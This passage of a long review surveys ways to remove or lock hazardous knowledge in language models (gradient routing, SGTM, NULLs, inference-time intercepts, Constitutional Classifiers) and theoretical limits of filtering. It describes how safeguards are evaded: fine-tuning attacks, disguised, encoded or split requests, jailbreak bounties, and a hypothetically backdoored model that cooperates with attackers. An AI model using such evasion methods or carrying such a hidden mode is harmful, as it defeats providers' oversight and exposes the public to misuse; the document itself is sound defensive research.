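Roland and colleagues repeated the experiment at seven model sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, and increased the training text in proportion. They kept virology and removed the other three domains. The removed domains scored 0.70 in the smallest GRAM model and 0.42 in the largest. With filtering, the score went from 0.67 to 0.42. Their explanation is that a small model mostly learns language in general, which it can learn from any text, while a large one learns more that is specific to a domain.

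Resistance to fine-tuning improved even more. The attack fully restored the removed domains in the 50-million-parameter GRAM model, with a score of 1.09, but reached only 0.45 at 5 billion parameters. Much of this improvement may come from the design of the test. The attacker had half a million tokens at every model size, which is more than a fifth of the text that the smallest baseline was trained on in each domain but only about 0.2% of the text for the largest. An attacker who can afford to fine-tune a larger model may well be able to collect more text.

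The compute ratio is also relative to a baseline that grows with the model. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. A provider concerned about what a user could do with the model would need to test that directly. The results for the two largest sizes also come from a single run each, and the researchers attribute one anomalous result, a virology score of 1.51 at 5 billion parameters, to a change in training settings.

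### Text without a label

All of these experiments assumed that every document had the right label. Real training collections are too large to label carefully, and a data filter gives no protection against an unlabelled virology paper, because the model still learns from it.

Roland and colleagues tested GRAM with missing labels by removing half of the labels and training models of 400 million parameters. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabelled text as general, while GRAM ran and updated all of its modules on it. With its modules switched off, GRAM scored 0.60 on the restricted domains, compared with 0.85 for the other two methods. Fine-tuning narrowed the gap by raising GRAM's score to 0.76, while the other scores stayed about the same.

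The proposed explanation, called absorption, is that once labelled papers have made one module good at virology, that module contributes most to predictions about virology, so unlabelled virology papers mainly change it too. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) found direct evidence of this with an earlier method, selective gradient masking (SGTM), two of whose developers also worked on GRAM.

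SGTM reserves a few attention heads and MLP neurons for the restricted subject and divides the training text into three groups. Clearly restricted text updates only the reserved weights. For clearly permitted text, SGTM switches those weights off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Uncertain text trains the whole model normally. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

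In one test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on stories in English and Spanish, then removed Spanish. They had left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After removal, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. They also found that the unlabelled Spanish mostly changed the reserved weights, as absorption predicts. Larger models leaked less, although the largest in this test was tiny by current standards.

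A second test used SGTM to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Wikipedia's own classifier labelled whole articles, so an article on medicine could contain biology without being labelled as biology. SGTM removed more biology than a strict filter that also discarded medicine, chemistry and environmental articles, and it kept more of those neighbouring subjects. It also slowed the learning of everything else, equivalent to needing about 5% or 6% more computation.

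Shilov and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on biology until they matched an ordinary model. The model treated with RMU, an unlearning method, needed 13 million tokens of biology text, while the SGTM model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million. The SGTM model resisted relearning partly because it was slightly weaker overall. In the later stages of fine-tuning, it did no better than a model trained with a weaker filter and stopped early to match its general ability.

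In GRAM's test and the Spanish one, the missing labels were chosen at random. In practice, a classifier is most likely to miss unusual documents, such as an otherwise harmless article that contains a dangerous passage. Absorption might work less well on text that doesn't resemble the labelled examples, and Roland and colleagues list this as a question for further research.

### A switch for every source

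GRAM needs a separate module for each subject, which is practical for four domains or perhaps twenty, but not for millions of people or publishers who might ask for removal. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) addresses that case with a design called NULLs, which divides the neurons in each MLP into a shared backbone that is always on and a large pool of "sinks". For each source, such as one article, a random number generator seeded with the source's name selects a small set of sinks.

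Nobody has to mark which facts are specific to a source. The backbone learns from every document, so updates from other sources keep disturbing a fact that appears in only one. Those updates disturb the source's own sinks much less, so the sinks learn the fact first. The backbone then has little left to correct and keeps mainly what many sources have in common.

Ghosal and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, treating each of about six million articles as a source. Each layer had 500 backbone neurons and a pool of 8,000 sink neurons, of which each article used 100. To remove an article, they switched on the sinks of the most similar other article instead of its own. Facts found only in the removed article mostly disappeared, while facts shared with other articles survived. This closely matched the results of retraining the model without the article. Two conventional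 unlearning methods damaged both kinds of fact at a similar rate.

They also revisited Harry Potter, the subject of Eldan and Russinovich's early unlearning experiment. This time they trained the model on web text grouped into 5,000 clusters, with the seven books as one more cluster. Given the opening words of the first book, the model wrote about Hogwarts with the Harry Potter sinks on and about a city council meeting with them off. With the sinks off, its loss on the books matched that of a model that had never trained on them.

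The result held up under attack. An automated search for prompts that would draw out passages from the books worked no better on NULLs than on the model that had never seen the books. When the researchers fine-tuned on part of the books and tested on the rest, NULLs relearned at the same pace as that model. Fine-tuning undid NPO, the unlearning method they used for comparison, within ten steps. However, the researchers removed only what the books had contributed, and both models could still have learned about Harry Potter from the web text.

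Permanent deletion is harder than these results suggest, because sources share sinks. With the numbers used for Wikipedia, each sink serves about 75,000 articles. Setting one article's sinks to zero would remove little more than 1% of every other article's sinks, but doing this for 80 articles would remove roughly 63% of the pool. The experiments avoided the problem by leaving all the weights in place. That works on a provider's server, but anyone who obtained the weights and the generator could enter an article's title and switch its sinks back on.

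NULLs also loses part of the advantage of a switch. To use what the model learned from one article, the software has to select that article's sinks. The experiments supplied the right selection, but a working service would have to match each question to a source, which is close to what an intercept does.

*Limited Memory Language Models* take the separation further by keeping facts in an external database, where the model looks them up. Deleting an entry removes the fact from the database without changing any weights, so this design suits facts such as a birthplace or a father's profession better than a skill such as programming. The model may still be able to produce a deleted fact, either because its weights learned it from a passage in which training failed to replace it with a lookup, or because the model can infer it from the remaining entries. A fair audit would therefore test the model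 after deletion and compare its answers with those of a model that never had the fact.

### Sorting text instead of questions

Unlike an intercept, a GRAM module changes what the model can do. With the virology module off, the model answers plain and disguised questions using the same weights, without the module. The provider has to know who is asking, but it doesn't have to recognise the question's topic.

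Hazardous material must be recognised during training, which is hardly easier. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier for hazardous biology that found 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. Using it as a filter meant discarding more than 8% of the training data. GRAM would send the wrongly flagged documents to a module instead, so authorised users could still benefit from them. But unlike a mistaken intercept, which is easy to correct, a mistake in sorting the training text stays in the model until the next training run.

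GRAM can't be added to a model that has already been trained, because the modules must be in place, and their subjects chosen, from the first step of training. If a provider decides a year later to restrict some branch of chemistry, it must use a filter or unlearning instead. LoRA has the same limitation when the base model has already learned the subject.

It is also unclear whether the separation would survive further training. The GRAM models were trained only to predict text, while a commercial assistant is also trained on instructions and human preferences. That training could teach the general weights some of what the modules contain, and Roland and colleagues haven't tested this. They also measured only loss, so they haven't tested whether a model with a module off fails at real tasks. GRAM has not been used in any production model, and Anthropic is "not sure it ever will be".

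A less immediate objection is that a capable model might work out the missing knowledge. When a reader raised this in an online discussion of Roland and colleagues' work, someone replied that removal would still help, because reconstructing virology from material in the prompt could take millions of tokens. That seems right for a whole field, but less so for a single missing step that the model could infer from general biology.

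Finally, anyone who has a module can use the knowledge in it. A developer that releases a model openly can leave the modules out, which gives users something close to a filtered model. But a thief who copies the complete weights from a provider's server gets every module. An authorised user gets the whole subject too, since the module that helps a virologist design a vaccine also contains whatever would help with a weapon. The provider would still need a way to judge individual requests from authorised users.

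## How intercepts recognise reworded and disguised questions

A provider has to identify a request's topic before it can judge the request, and users don't always name the topic. Someone curious about Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father can paraphrase the question, describe her without giving her name, ask in Spanish or put the question in a story. An intercept's miss rate on such questions depends largely on which text it examines and what it compares that text with.

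### From shared words to whole exchanges

The simplest intercepts, like the keyword search that did so well on TOFU, look for words that a question shares with a stored text. BM25, a formula from search engines, scores these shared words and gives rare ones, such as a surname, more weight than common ones. Neither method can connect "What did her dad do for a living?" with a note about a father's profession, because the two have no important word in common.

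A sentence encoder can often make that connection. It is a small model that turns a whole text into a vector, and its training places texts with similar meanings close together. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The similarity score is 1 when the vectors for two texts point the same way and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The intercept stops a question if its similarity to the locked material reaches a threshold.

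| Question | Score | Threshold 0.55 | Threshold 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is the profession of Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father? | 0.83 | stopped | stopped |
| How does Hsiao Yun-Hwa's dad earn his living? | 0.74 | stopped | stopped |
| What does the father of a certain Taiwanese leadership writer do? | 0.48 | let through | stopped |
| Can you recommend a Taiwanese book on leadership? | 0.51 | let through | stopped |

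At a threshold of 0.55, the intercept catches the paraphrase but misses the indirect question. Lowering the threshold to 0.45 catches the indirect question too, but also stops a harmless request for a book. No threshold can catch the indirect question and let the book request through, because the book request has the higher score.

A trained classifier may recognise reworded and disguised questions, since it learns the boundary from examples of locked and permitted questions instead of relying on general similarity. ECO uses one. Such classifiers derive from the one in SERAC, a method for correcting a model's facts without changing its weights, which Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*. SERAC keeps the corrections in a memory, and a scope classifier estimates whether a new question falls within the scope of any of them. If it does, a second,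 smaller model answers using the correction; otherwise the original model answers. A correction should apply to rewordings of a question and to its direct implications but not to neighbouring questions, and a topic lock has to draw the same boundary.

The most thorough intercepts use a model that reads the question and answer together, so they can recognise the topic from the answer even when the question disguises it.

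### Redirecting the model after a match

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, published in May 2026, presents GUARD-IT, a gate that needs no training. GUARD-IT relies on similarity between vectors, and an encoder outside the model decides when the gate acts. An operator can therefore use the same matching component with any model.

To prepare a lock, the operator encodes every text in the forget set as a vector and sorts the vectors into clusters of related texts. The software then runs each cluster through the language model and averages the activations at one layer, about a quarter of the way up, to represent the cluster's content inside the model. It also computes an average for the retain set. The whole preparation took 1.3 to 10.6 minutes on one GPU.

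When a question arrives, the encoder compares it with the centre of each cluster, and every cluster with a similarity of at least 0.55 becomes active. If none does, the model runs unchanged. Otherwise, the software combines the averages of the active clusters into a vector p and removes the part that p shares with the retain-set average r:

v = p − (p · r / ‖r‖²) r

It rescales v to the typical length of an activation, subtracts a fraction α of it from the activation h, and restores the original length:

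h_new = (h − αv) · ‖h‖ / ‖h − αv‖

The activation changes direction but keeps its length, which avoids disturbing the later layers. The answer usually stays fluent but becomes vague or wrong. For example, one invented author's father is a florist and their mother is a game developer. Under GUARD-IT, a 3-billion-parameter model gave the mother's profession as florist and the father's as chef. An 8-billion-parameter model gave both professions correctly, so recognising a question does not guarantee withholding the answer.

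The gate also protects permitted questions. When the researchers removed it and redirected the activations for every question, a 1-billion-parameter model's score on permitted material fell from 0.60 to zero. They set the threshold using 5,000 passages of general web text, which scored well below 0.55. Questions about TOFU's permitted authors were a harder case, because their scores clustered near 0.42 but some were above the threshold.

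With ten authors locked, the gate acted on 86% of plain, undisguised questions about them and missed the other 14%. It also acted on 1% of unrelated questions.

In another test, the researchers replaced the encoder with BM25, and the results were just as good. They conclude that the gate only needs to recognise the broad topic. A simpler explanation is that nearly all TOFU questions name the author, which suits a word-matching method like BM25.

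A match can also be detectable. Researchers can often tell whether a text was in a model's training data by measuring the probability the model assigns to it. Before the lock, such tests separated the material to be locked from unseen text almost perfectly, scoring 1.00 where guessing gives 0.5. With the gate active, four of the five tests scored about 0.25, because the model now assigned lower probability to the locked texts than to text it had never seen. Someone who knew about the gate could reverse the test and score about 0.75.

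### When the topic returns in mid-answer

GUARD-IT decides whether to act based on the question, but an answer can begin harmlessly and drift back to the locked topic. *ST2U* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2026) calls this re-entry. Each word a model chooses depends on all the text before it, so a correction that makes the opening sentence safe may have little effect several sentences later.

Their method, published in August 2026, checks the activations at every token. To prepare it, the operator needs pairs of passages, one with the restricted details and one that covers the same ground without them. The software condenses each activation into 32 numbers, z, that help to distinguish the two versions, and estimates how common any given z is in each. The risk is

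s(z) = log d_restricted(z) − log d_sanitised(z)

where each d is an estimated density. If the risk exceeds a threshold, the software shifts z towards lower risk and leaves the rest of the activation alone. It also keeps a running memory m of its corrections:

m_t = γ m_{t−1} + (1 − γ) q_t v_t

Here v_t is the direction of the latest correction, q_t increases with how far the risk exceeded the threshold, and γ controls how slowly old corrections fade. The memory influences the direction of later corrections, but the software uses only the part that runs along the risk boundary, so past corrections can't cancel the push towards lower risk.

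On hazardous-knowledge prompts, restricted content reappeared in 13.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers with the memory and 37.5% without it. Four other methods that intervene while the model is running had rates between 32.3% and 53.1%. The memory made generation take 2.2 times as long and lowered the MMLU score from 64.4% to 60.6%.

A re-entry rate counts answers in which the software first suppressed the topic but later failed to keep it suppressed. It excludes missed matches, where the software never recognised the topic, although those answers might reveal just as much.

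### Correcting a draft against a list

CURE, the output filter that Kim and colleagues published in September 2025, uses BM25, a word-matching search, to pick out the relevant entries from its list of locked facts. This works better than matching on the question alone because the search also uses the model's draft answer. If the user never names Hsiao Yun-Hwa, "civil engineer" in the draft can still lead to the right entry.

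A corrector, which is a small adapter on the main model, makes the final decision. Kim and colleagues trained it by showing it the same draft twice, once with a list containing a fact that the draft revealed and once with a list of similar facts that the draft did not reveal. The corrector had to report a leak only in the first case, so it learned to compare a draft with whatever list it received. An operator can therefore lock a new fact by adding it to the list, whereas a question classifier usually needs further training.

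A second stage of training taught the corrector to prefer the rewritten answer to the original. The unchanged model answered 49.5% of the WMDP questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 32.0% with the untrained version of CURE, 2.4% after the first stage of training and 1.3% after the second. CURE rewrites a draft only if it finds a leak, which limited the increase in average response time on TOFU to about a third.

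The 1.3% accuracy on WMDP is oddly low, since guessing would give about 25%. To score that far below chance, the system must be using the correct answer to avoid it, so its answers still carry information about which option is right.

### Paraphrases and changed formats

GUARD-IT worked equally well on original and reworded questions about the locked authors, with identical curves across all the strengths of redirection its developers tried. When they built the lock from paraphrased texts, redirection was weaker, and equally so for both sets of questions. The encoder therefore seems more robust to new wording than the stored activations are.

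However, the test covered only one model, with a billion parameters, and the smallest of TOFU's forget sets, which has two authors and 40 questions. It measured the quality of the answers, not how often the gate acted. The developers call the gate "paraphrase-invariant by construction" because encoders learn to place paraphrases close together. That claim is too strong, because training makes this likely but can't ensure that every paraphrase lands on the right side of a threshold.

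Chen and colleagues tested more varied changes on a larger model. They combined paraphrases, masked words and altered formats in one set of requests, so the effect of each is unknown. The table compares ST2U with four other methods on Llama-3.1-8B. SEGUE adjusts word probabilities during generation, SCANS shifts activations, ICUL puts instructions in the prompt, and RMU is the unlearning method from earlier sections. The figures are percentages, and lower is better.

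| Method | Ordinary WMDP requests | Reworded or reformatted | After harmless conversation | 32 answers sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST2U | 13.8 | 14.6 | 17.6 | 19.3 |
| SEGUE | 32.3 | 39.5 | 45.7 | 48.5 |
| SCANS | 53.1 | 59.2 | 66.5 | 64.9 |
| ICUL | 82.8 | 86.2 | 89.1 | 87.1 |
| RMU | 19.8 | 27.6 | 32.4 | 38.0 |

The figures for the first three methods are re-entry rates. ICUL and RMU make no corrections during an answer, so for them Chen and colleagues counted any disclosure of restricted content. Comparing RMU directly with ST2U is therefore risky. It is safer to compare each method's rate on modified requests with its own rate on the originals, provided that the modified requests also came from WMDP, as those in an accompanying test did. If they did, rewording and reformatting raised the disclosure rate of RMU, the unlearned model, by about eight points, a larger increase than for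 any of the intercepts. ST2U's re-entry rate rose by less than one point.

That would fit Elhelo and colleagues' finding that models use separate components for different question formats. An intercept that checks only the question doesn't depend on those components, although a new format can still cause it to misclassify a question.

### Other languages

The better measurements for questions in another language come from unlearned models. In *OFMU*, Asif and Amiri (2025) tested six unlearning methods on Llama-2-7B, with ten of TOFU's authors as the forget set. They rewrote the questions as paraphrases, as questions requiring two or three steps of reasoning, and as questions in a second language with a request to answer in English.

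Their own method, OFMU, alternates between forgetting and repair. In the forgetting steps it increases

Φ(θ) = L_forget(θ) − β · sim(∇L_forget, ∇L_retain)

where each L is the model's average error on one set and each ∇L is the direction in which changing the weights θ would increase that error fastest. The second term penalises changes that would harm both sets at once. A repair step then reduces the error on the retain set without straying far from the point that the forgetting steps reached.

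Asif and Amiri scored the results with TOFU's statistical comparison, in which a higher number means the model is harder to distinguish from one that was never trained on the authors. OFMU scored 0.44 on paraphrases, 0.38 on multi-step questions and 0.37 on questions in another language. On the same three types of question, NPO scored 0.41, 0.34 and 0.33, and RMU scored 0.28, 0.24 and 0.22. The other three methods followed the same pattern, with questions in another language slightly harder than paraphrases.

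The scores are less useful for judging how much any rewording matters. In the paper's main test, with the same number of authors, OFMU scored only 0.14 and RMU almost zero. Taken at face value, the difference would mean that rewording the questions made the models forget better, which is hard to believe. A smaller sample of questions might explain the gap, because it makes two models harder to tell apart. The scores also can't be converted into the share of questions that leaked.

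The tests of GUARD-IT and CURE used English questions, so they give no comparable figure for intercepts. A word filter would probably recognise little apart from names written in the same script. An encoder or classifier can only recognise a question in a language its training covered. Checking the draft answer should help in the situation Asif and Amiri tested, because an English answer contains the English words on the list, whatever the language of the question.

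### Questions that take several steps

The indirect question about a Taiwanese leadership writer requires the model to work out who she is before recalling what her father does. To test many such questions, Kim and colleagues locked 20 of TOFU's authors and had GPT-4o write five general versions of each of the 400 questions about them, leaving out the author's name. GPT-4o then judged whether each answer revealed the locked fact.

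The table shows the percentage of answers that leaked, for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column measures how much of the correct answer the model still gave to questions about permitted authors, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Method | Direct questions | Indirect questions | Permitted authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 98.3 | 15.6 | 0.995 |
| Instruction to forget | 58.5 | 22.4 | 0.865 |
| ECO (classifier of questions) | 12.8 | 13.9 | 0.980 |
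| CURE (corrector of drafts) | 2.3 | 4.8 | 0.995 |
| RMU (unlearning) | 4.0 | 14.6 | 0.991 |
| NPO (unlearning) | 8.5 | 3.2 | 0.486 |
| Gradient difference (unlearning) | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.540 |

Even the unchanged model leaked on only 15.6% of the indirect questions, presumably because a vague description fits many people and the model often answers about someone else. ECO's rate of 13.9% is therefore close to no protection. It prevented about a ninth of the leaks, although it had prevented most of them on direct questions. RMU prevented even fewer. It had apparently learned to suppress answers to questions that name the author, so its weakness is much like that of a classifier trained on such questions.

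The instruction to forget made results worse on indirect questions, perhaps because it pointed the model to the person the question left unnamed.

NPO and gradient difference leaked least among the unlearning methods, but they also erased about half of what the model knew about permitted authors. CURE kept all of that knowledge and prevented 69% of the indirect leaks. Some of the remaining leaks may have been guesses. TOFU's invented authors have similar lives, so a model that had never seen the locked authors still stated a locked fact in 3.6% of its answers to indirect questions and 23.8% of its answers to direct ones.

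This is the clearest evidence that an intercept should check the answer, but the test favoured CURE in one respect. Kim and colleagues had trained the corrector on direct and indirect questions about other TOFU authors. The training data did not include the locked authors, but its questions were in the same style as the test's. ECO's classifier had no such training.

### Requests late in a conversation

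Chen and colleagues also tested conversations containing five ordinary exam questions and one hazardous question at a random position. They counted any restricted content, whether or not the software had suppressed it earlier, so this measure is closer to a missed-match rate than the re-entry rate is. Restricted content appeared in 15.7% of conversations with ST2U and in 40.4% when they switched off its memory.

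The memory also cut the total correction per answer by more than half, although individual corrections stayed about the same size. Answers were shorter too, but not by enough to explain the drop.

In a second test, the user made harmless conversation before asking for the restricted material. This raised the rates for all five methods (see the earlier table). They rose by about four points for ST2U and about thirteen for RMU and SCANS.

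In both tests, the restricted request arrived in a single message. A request spread over several messages is a different problem, because none of them need resemble the topic. An intercept that encodes only the latest message has only a fragment to match, and harmless text may dilute the fragments if it encodes the whole conversation. Checking each draft separately may not help if every answer reveals only a little. AAAC, the gate for company departments, has the same weakness. A remedy has to consider the conversation as a whole.

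### Deliberate disguise

GUARD-IT tests seven kinds of disguise, including role-play, hypothetical framing and false claims of authority. The disguises reduced the share of locked questions on which the gate acted from 86% to 74%. The overlap between the model's answers and the locked facts was 0.37 with the gate on and 0.63 with it off. These disguises were mild because each left the original question intact within the surrounding text. Also rewording the question would give the encoder less to match.

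People can also retry a request. When Chen and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each request, ST2U's re-entry rate was 19.3%, compared with 13.8% for ordinary requests. They also tested an attacker who could disturb the model's activations directly but could not switch off the protective software. This attack restored 1.2 percentage points of accuracy on hazardous questions under ST2U and 15.8 points under SCANS.

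Anthropic designed its Constitutional Classifiers for more determined opponents. It trains them from a constitution, a set of written rules that list what is permitted and forbidden in a field (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025, *Constitutional Classifiers*). The rules might allow recipes for mustard, for instance, but not for mustard gas. A language model writes many requests and answers for each category, and further steps translate these, change their style and disguise them in known ways. The training data therefore includes many forms of the same forbidden topic, along with harmless requests that resemble it. If the rules change, the company can generate new examples and retrain the classifier.

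The 2025 system had two such classifiers. One checked the request, and the other estimated after each token the model wrote whether the answer was becoming harmful, so it could stop the answer partway through. Participants in a bug bounty spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more searching an early version for a universal jailbreak, a single approach that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden test questions. Nobody found one, but that version refused too many harmless requests to be practical.

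A later version did better on this point. Its classifiers cut the success rate of 10,000 synthetic requests that used known disguises from 86% to 4.4%. The system refused an additional 0.38% of ordinary traffic and needed 23.7% more computation. The 4.4% is an average over program-generated disguises, and people who can adapt to each refusal are harder to stop. In a public challenge in February 2025, four participants got through all eight levels.

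One weakness of the design was that it judged the request and the answer separately. A request can seem innocent on its own, and so can an answer that refers to forbidden things by harmless names. A reader needs both to tell what the answer means. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two separate classifiers with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer in the context of the conversation.

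Reading every exchange in full with a large classifier takes a lot of computation, so the new system works in two stages. A small first stage screens all traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more powerful classifier. The system also reduces computation by using linear probes, which read activations the main model has already computed. Together, these changes let it run on a fortieth of the computation needed by an exchange classifier that reads everything. Anthropic reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the system (red-teaming), and that it refused 0.05% of production traffic, or about 500 in every million questions.

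## What theory says about the limits of filtering and deletion

Testers spent 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's newer classifiers, which shows how hard that system was to beat but not that it has no gaps. Some researchers have instead tried to prove what filtering or deletion could achieve in principle. Their results are mostly discouraging, but they rest on assumptions that fit some real services much better than others.

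### Judging what a program does

*Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) starts from the fact that language models read and write computer programs. A provider that wants to block programs that behave in a certain way, such as malware, needs a filter that can judge what a program would do. The paper calls this semantic censorship. Checking a text for a pattern, such as a name, is syntactic censorship and is much easier.

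Rice's theorem, from 1953, rules out a perfect semantic filter for programs. If some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no procedure can decide correctly for every program whether it has that behaviour. To see why, suppose a filter could always determine whether a program prints a locked fact. For any calculation, we can write a program that first carries it out and then prints the fact. This program prints the fact only if the calculation finishes. We could then use the filter to work out whether any given calculation finishes, but Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

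Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real systems, because it assumes unlimited memory and inputs of any length. They reply that malware detectors also deal with finite programs and still struggle against people trying to evade them.

The theorem also doesn't prevent a provider from blocking every program that the filter can't verify, which would produce many false positives but no missed matches. Most topic locks concern facts rather than the behaviour of programs, so undecidability gives little reason to doubt a filter that only has to recognise, for example, what Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father did for a living.

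### Answers in a private code

A second result in the same paper applies to texts of up to a fixed length n, so it doesn't depend on infinity. It assumes that the model can rewrite its answer by any reversible rule the user specifies, and that a coded version of a forbidden text is just as forbidden as the original if the reader can decode it.

Suppose that in a code known only to the user and the model, "the weather is fine" stands for "civil engineer". A filter that sees only the remark about the weather can't tell whether it is about the weather. The proof generalises this. Let Σⁿ be the set of all texts up to length n, and P the set that the filter permits. If P contains some texts but not others, there is a reversible rule that turns a forbidden text into a permitted one. That permitted text might then be the forbidden one in code, so the filter should have stopped it. Only two filters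 avoid the contradiction:

P = ∅ or P = Σⁿ

The first stops everything and the second stops nothing.

This version matters for real systems because the filter lacks the code, and more memory or speed wouldn't make up for that. The assumption about the model's abilities also becomes more realistic as models get better at following complicated instructions and gain tools for running programs.

However, the result covers only filters that check the answer alone. The user normally has to explain the code to the model, so a filter that reads both the request and the answer has access to the explanation. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't apply to such filters. Anthropic's exchange classifier is a filter of this kind. A provider can also block answers that its filter can't read, though this inconveniences people with legitimate uses for unusual formats.

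### Forbidden wholes from permitted parts

Reading the whole exchange doesn't help if every exchange is harmless. Glukhov and colleagues write a forbidden text w as

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)

where each e is a part that the filter permits and S is the structure that joins the parts. A user who knows S can ask for the parts in separate conversations and assemble them. They call this a mosaic prompt.

Locking the fact that Ron and Ginny Weasley are siblings leaves the same gap as deleting it, because someone can ask about each one's parents separately and infer it. A filter would correctly let both answers through, since neither contains the locked fact. In the worst case, a model that can give only two different answers could reveal any text one bit at a time, unless something stops the requests.

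The argument assumes that the user knows how the parts fit together. If the parts are as small as letters, the user must already know the text to put them in order, and so gains nothing. The danger comes from people who understand the general plan but can't produce the pieces. Glukhov and colleagues say the practical risk needs judging case by case. *Position* doesn't estimate how many such people there are for any given topic. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) studies attackers who don't know the answer to the overall task and want a strong model's help with it.

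The natural defence is to monitor accounts over time, since a series of requests may reveal a purpose that no single request does. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) evaluates monitors on whole sequences of messages. An alarm has to fall within a certain window, so a monitor can't score well just by raising one at the first message. The benchmark also allows for requests spread over many messages and routed through different tools and outside agents, none of which receives the whole request. Glukhov and colleagues also consider requests split across separate accounts and other companies' models. A provider may be able to link the same person's accounts, but it can't read a competitor's logs.

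A topic lock has one advantage here. Under the benchmark's assumptions, nobody can list all harmful aims in advance, but a provider that locks a topic has already chosen it and can look for sets of questions that surround it.

### A filter weaker than its model

A provider also has to decide how much computing power to give its filter. A filter that reads every request must be fast and cheap to run, so it is usually much smaller than the model. Llama Guard 4, one of the larger open filters, has about 12 billion parameters. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) uses cryptography to show how filtering can fail when the filter is much smaller than the model.

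Suppose the model performs about t steps of computation for each token and the filter is limited to about t^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If t is a trillion and ε is one half, the filter gets a million steps. The model can then decode a request that takes a billion steps to decode, but the filter can't.

To guarantee that some requests have this property, the proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but slow to solve, even with extra processors, because each step of the solution depends on the previous one. Cryptographers have several candidates whose security rests on unproven assumptions.

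Given that assumption, take any source of honest requests that is varied enough. The theorem states that there exist a model and a source of harmful requests such that the model carries out the harmful requests, and every filter within the limit satisfies

|P(filter stops a harmful request) − P(filter stops an honest request)| ≤ δ

where δ is very small. In terms of the two error rates used to judge intercepts, this means

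missed-match rate + false-positive rate ≥ 1 − δ

A filter that caught 95% of these harmful requests would also block about 95% of honest ones, and changing its threshold can't improve how well it separates the two.

The theorem establishes only that an exploitable model exists. The proof constructs such a model by giving an ordinary one an added mode that solves the puzzle and obeys the instructions inside. As Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) explain in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, the theorem doesn't show that any particular, honestly trained model can be exploited.

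Ball and colleagues have two replies. First, when outsiders such as regulators impose a filter on a model they can't inspect, the filter has to work for every model, so one counterexample defeats it. Second, in an earlier version of the paper, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), they admit that the model's behaviour may look contrived but point out that attackers have exploited contrived weaknesses before. In 2016, thieves took more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

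The first reply is convincing for regulators but less so for a provider that trained its own model and has no reason to think it contains such a mode. The provider should still take some notice, because capable models will follow complicated instructions without a special mode built in. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that other researchers got past the filters of several commercial chatbots with disguises far simpler than the theorem requires. In Ball and colleagues' own tests, disguises that needed decoding raised one small filter's missed-match rate from 34% to between 66% and 88%. But a larger filter could have decoded those disguises, so the tests illustrate the weakness of small filters rather than the theorem.

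The earlier version also considers a model that cooperates with the attacker, for example by sharing a secret with them. In that case, no filter fast enough to be practical is safe, even if it is more powerful than the model. This matters mainly if someone has tampered with the training.

The 2026 paper proves a similar result for filters on answers, which holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. It applies when recognising the harm takes more computation than the filter can perform. Ball and colleagues give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. They also say that output filters are easy to build where harm is easy to recognise. A locked fact is usually easy to recognise, provided it appears in plain words.

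### Stronger filters and filters inside the model

The theorem about requests no longer applies if the filter is as powerful as the model, but Marinov and Fitzgerald give reasons not to rely on this. Anyone who trusted such a filter could use it in place of the model. If they didn't trust it, they would have the same problem with it as with the model, and someone might design requests to fool the filter.

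The first reason is weaker for a topic lock, because the provider lets the model answer on everything else and only needs a judgement about one topic. A second copy of the same model could make that judgement, perhaps doubling the computation.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filtering needs access to the model's internals and computing resources comparable to the model's, and that spending on safety must match or exceed spending on capability. These conclusions go further than their proof, which shows only that a filter with much less computing power than the model can fail in the worst case. It doesn't show that a filter with equal computing power will succeed, and it doesn't cover moderate differences. In the example above, a filter with a tenth of the model's computing power could run 100 billion steps, far more than the million at which the theorem applies.

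Looking inside the model may be a cheaper remedy. If the model works out what a disguised request means, the result should appear somewhere in its activations, where a gate can read it without repeating the work. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026), which deals with testing models rather than filtering requests, explains how access of this kind changes the problem. The tester no longer has to find the hidden trigger, but does need an accurate probe. The paper measures a probe's quality as

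γ = specificity + sensitivity − 1

A probe's sensitivity is the share of harmful cases it catches, and its specificity is the share of harmless cases it passes. The score γ is their sum minus one, which equals one minus the sum of the two error rates, so the weak filters in the theorem stay near γ = 0. A probe that caught 90% of harmful cases and passed 99% of harmless ones would score 0.89, but nothing guarantees such a score. Glukhov and colleagues left methods that read activations out of their analysis because activations are only a proxy for what a text means, and attackers may be able to fool a detector that relies on them.

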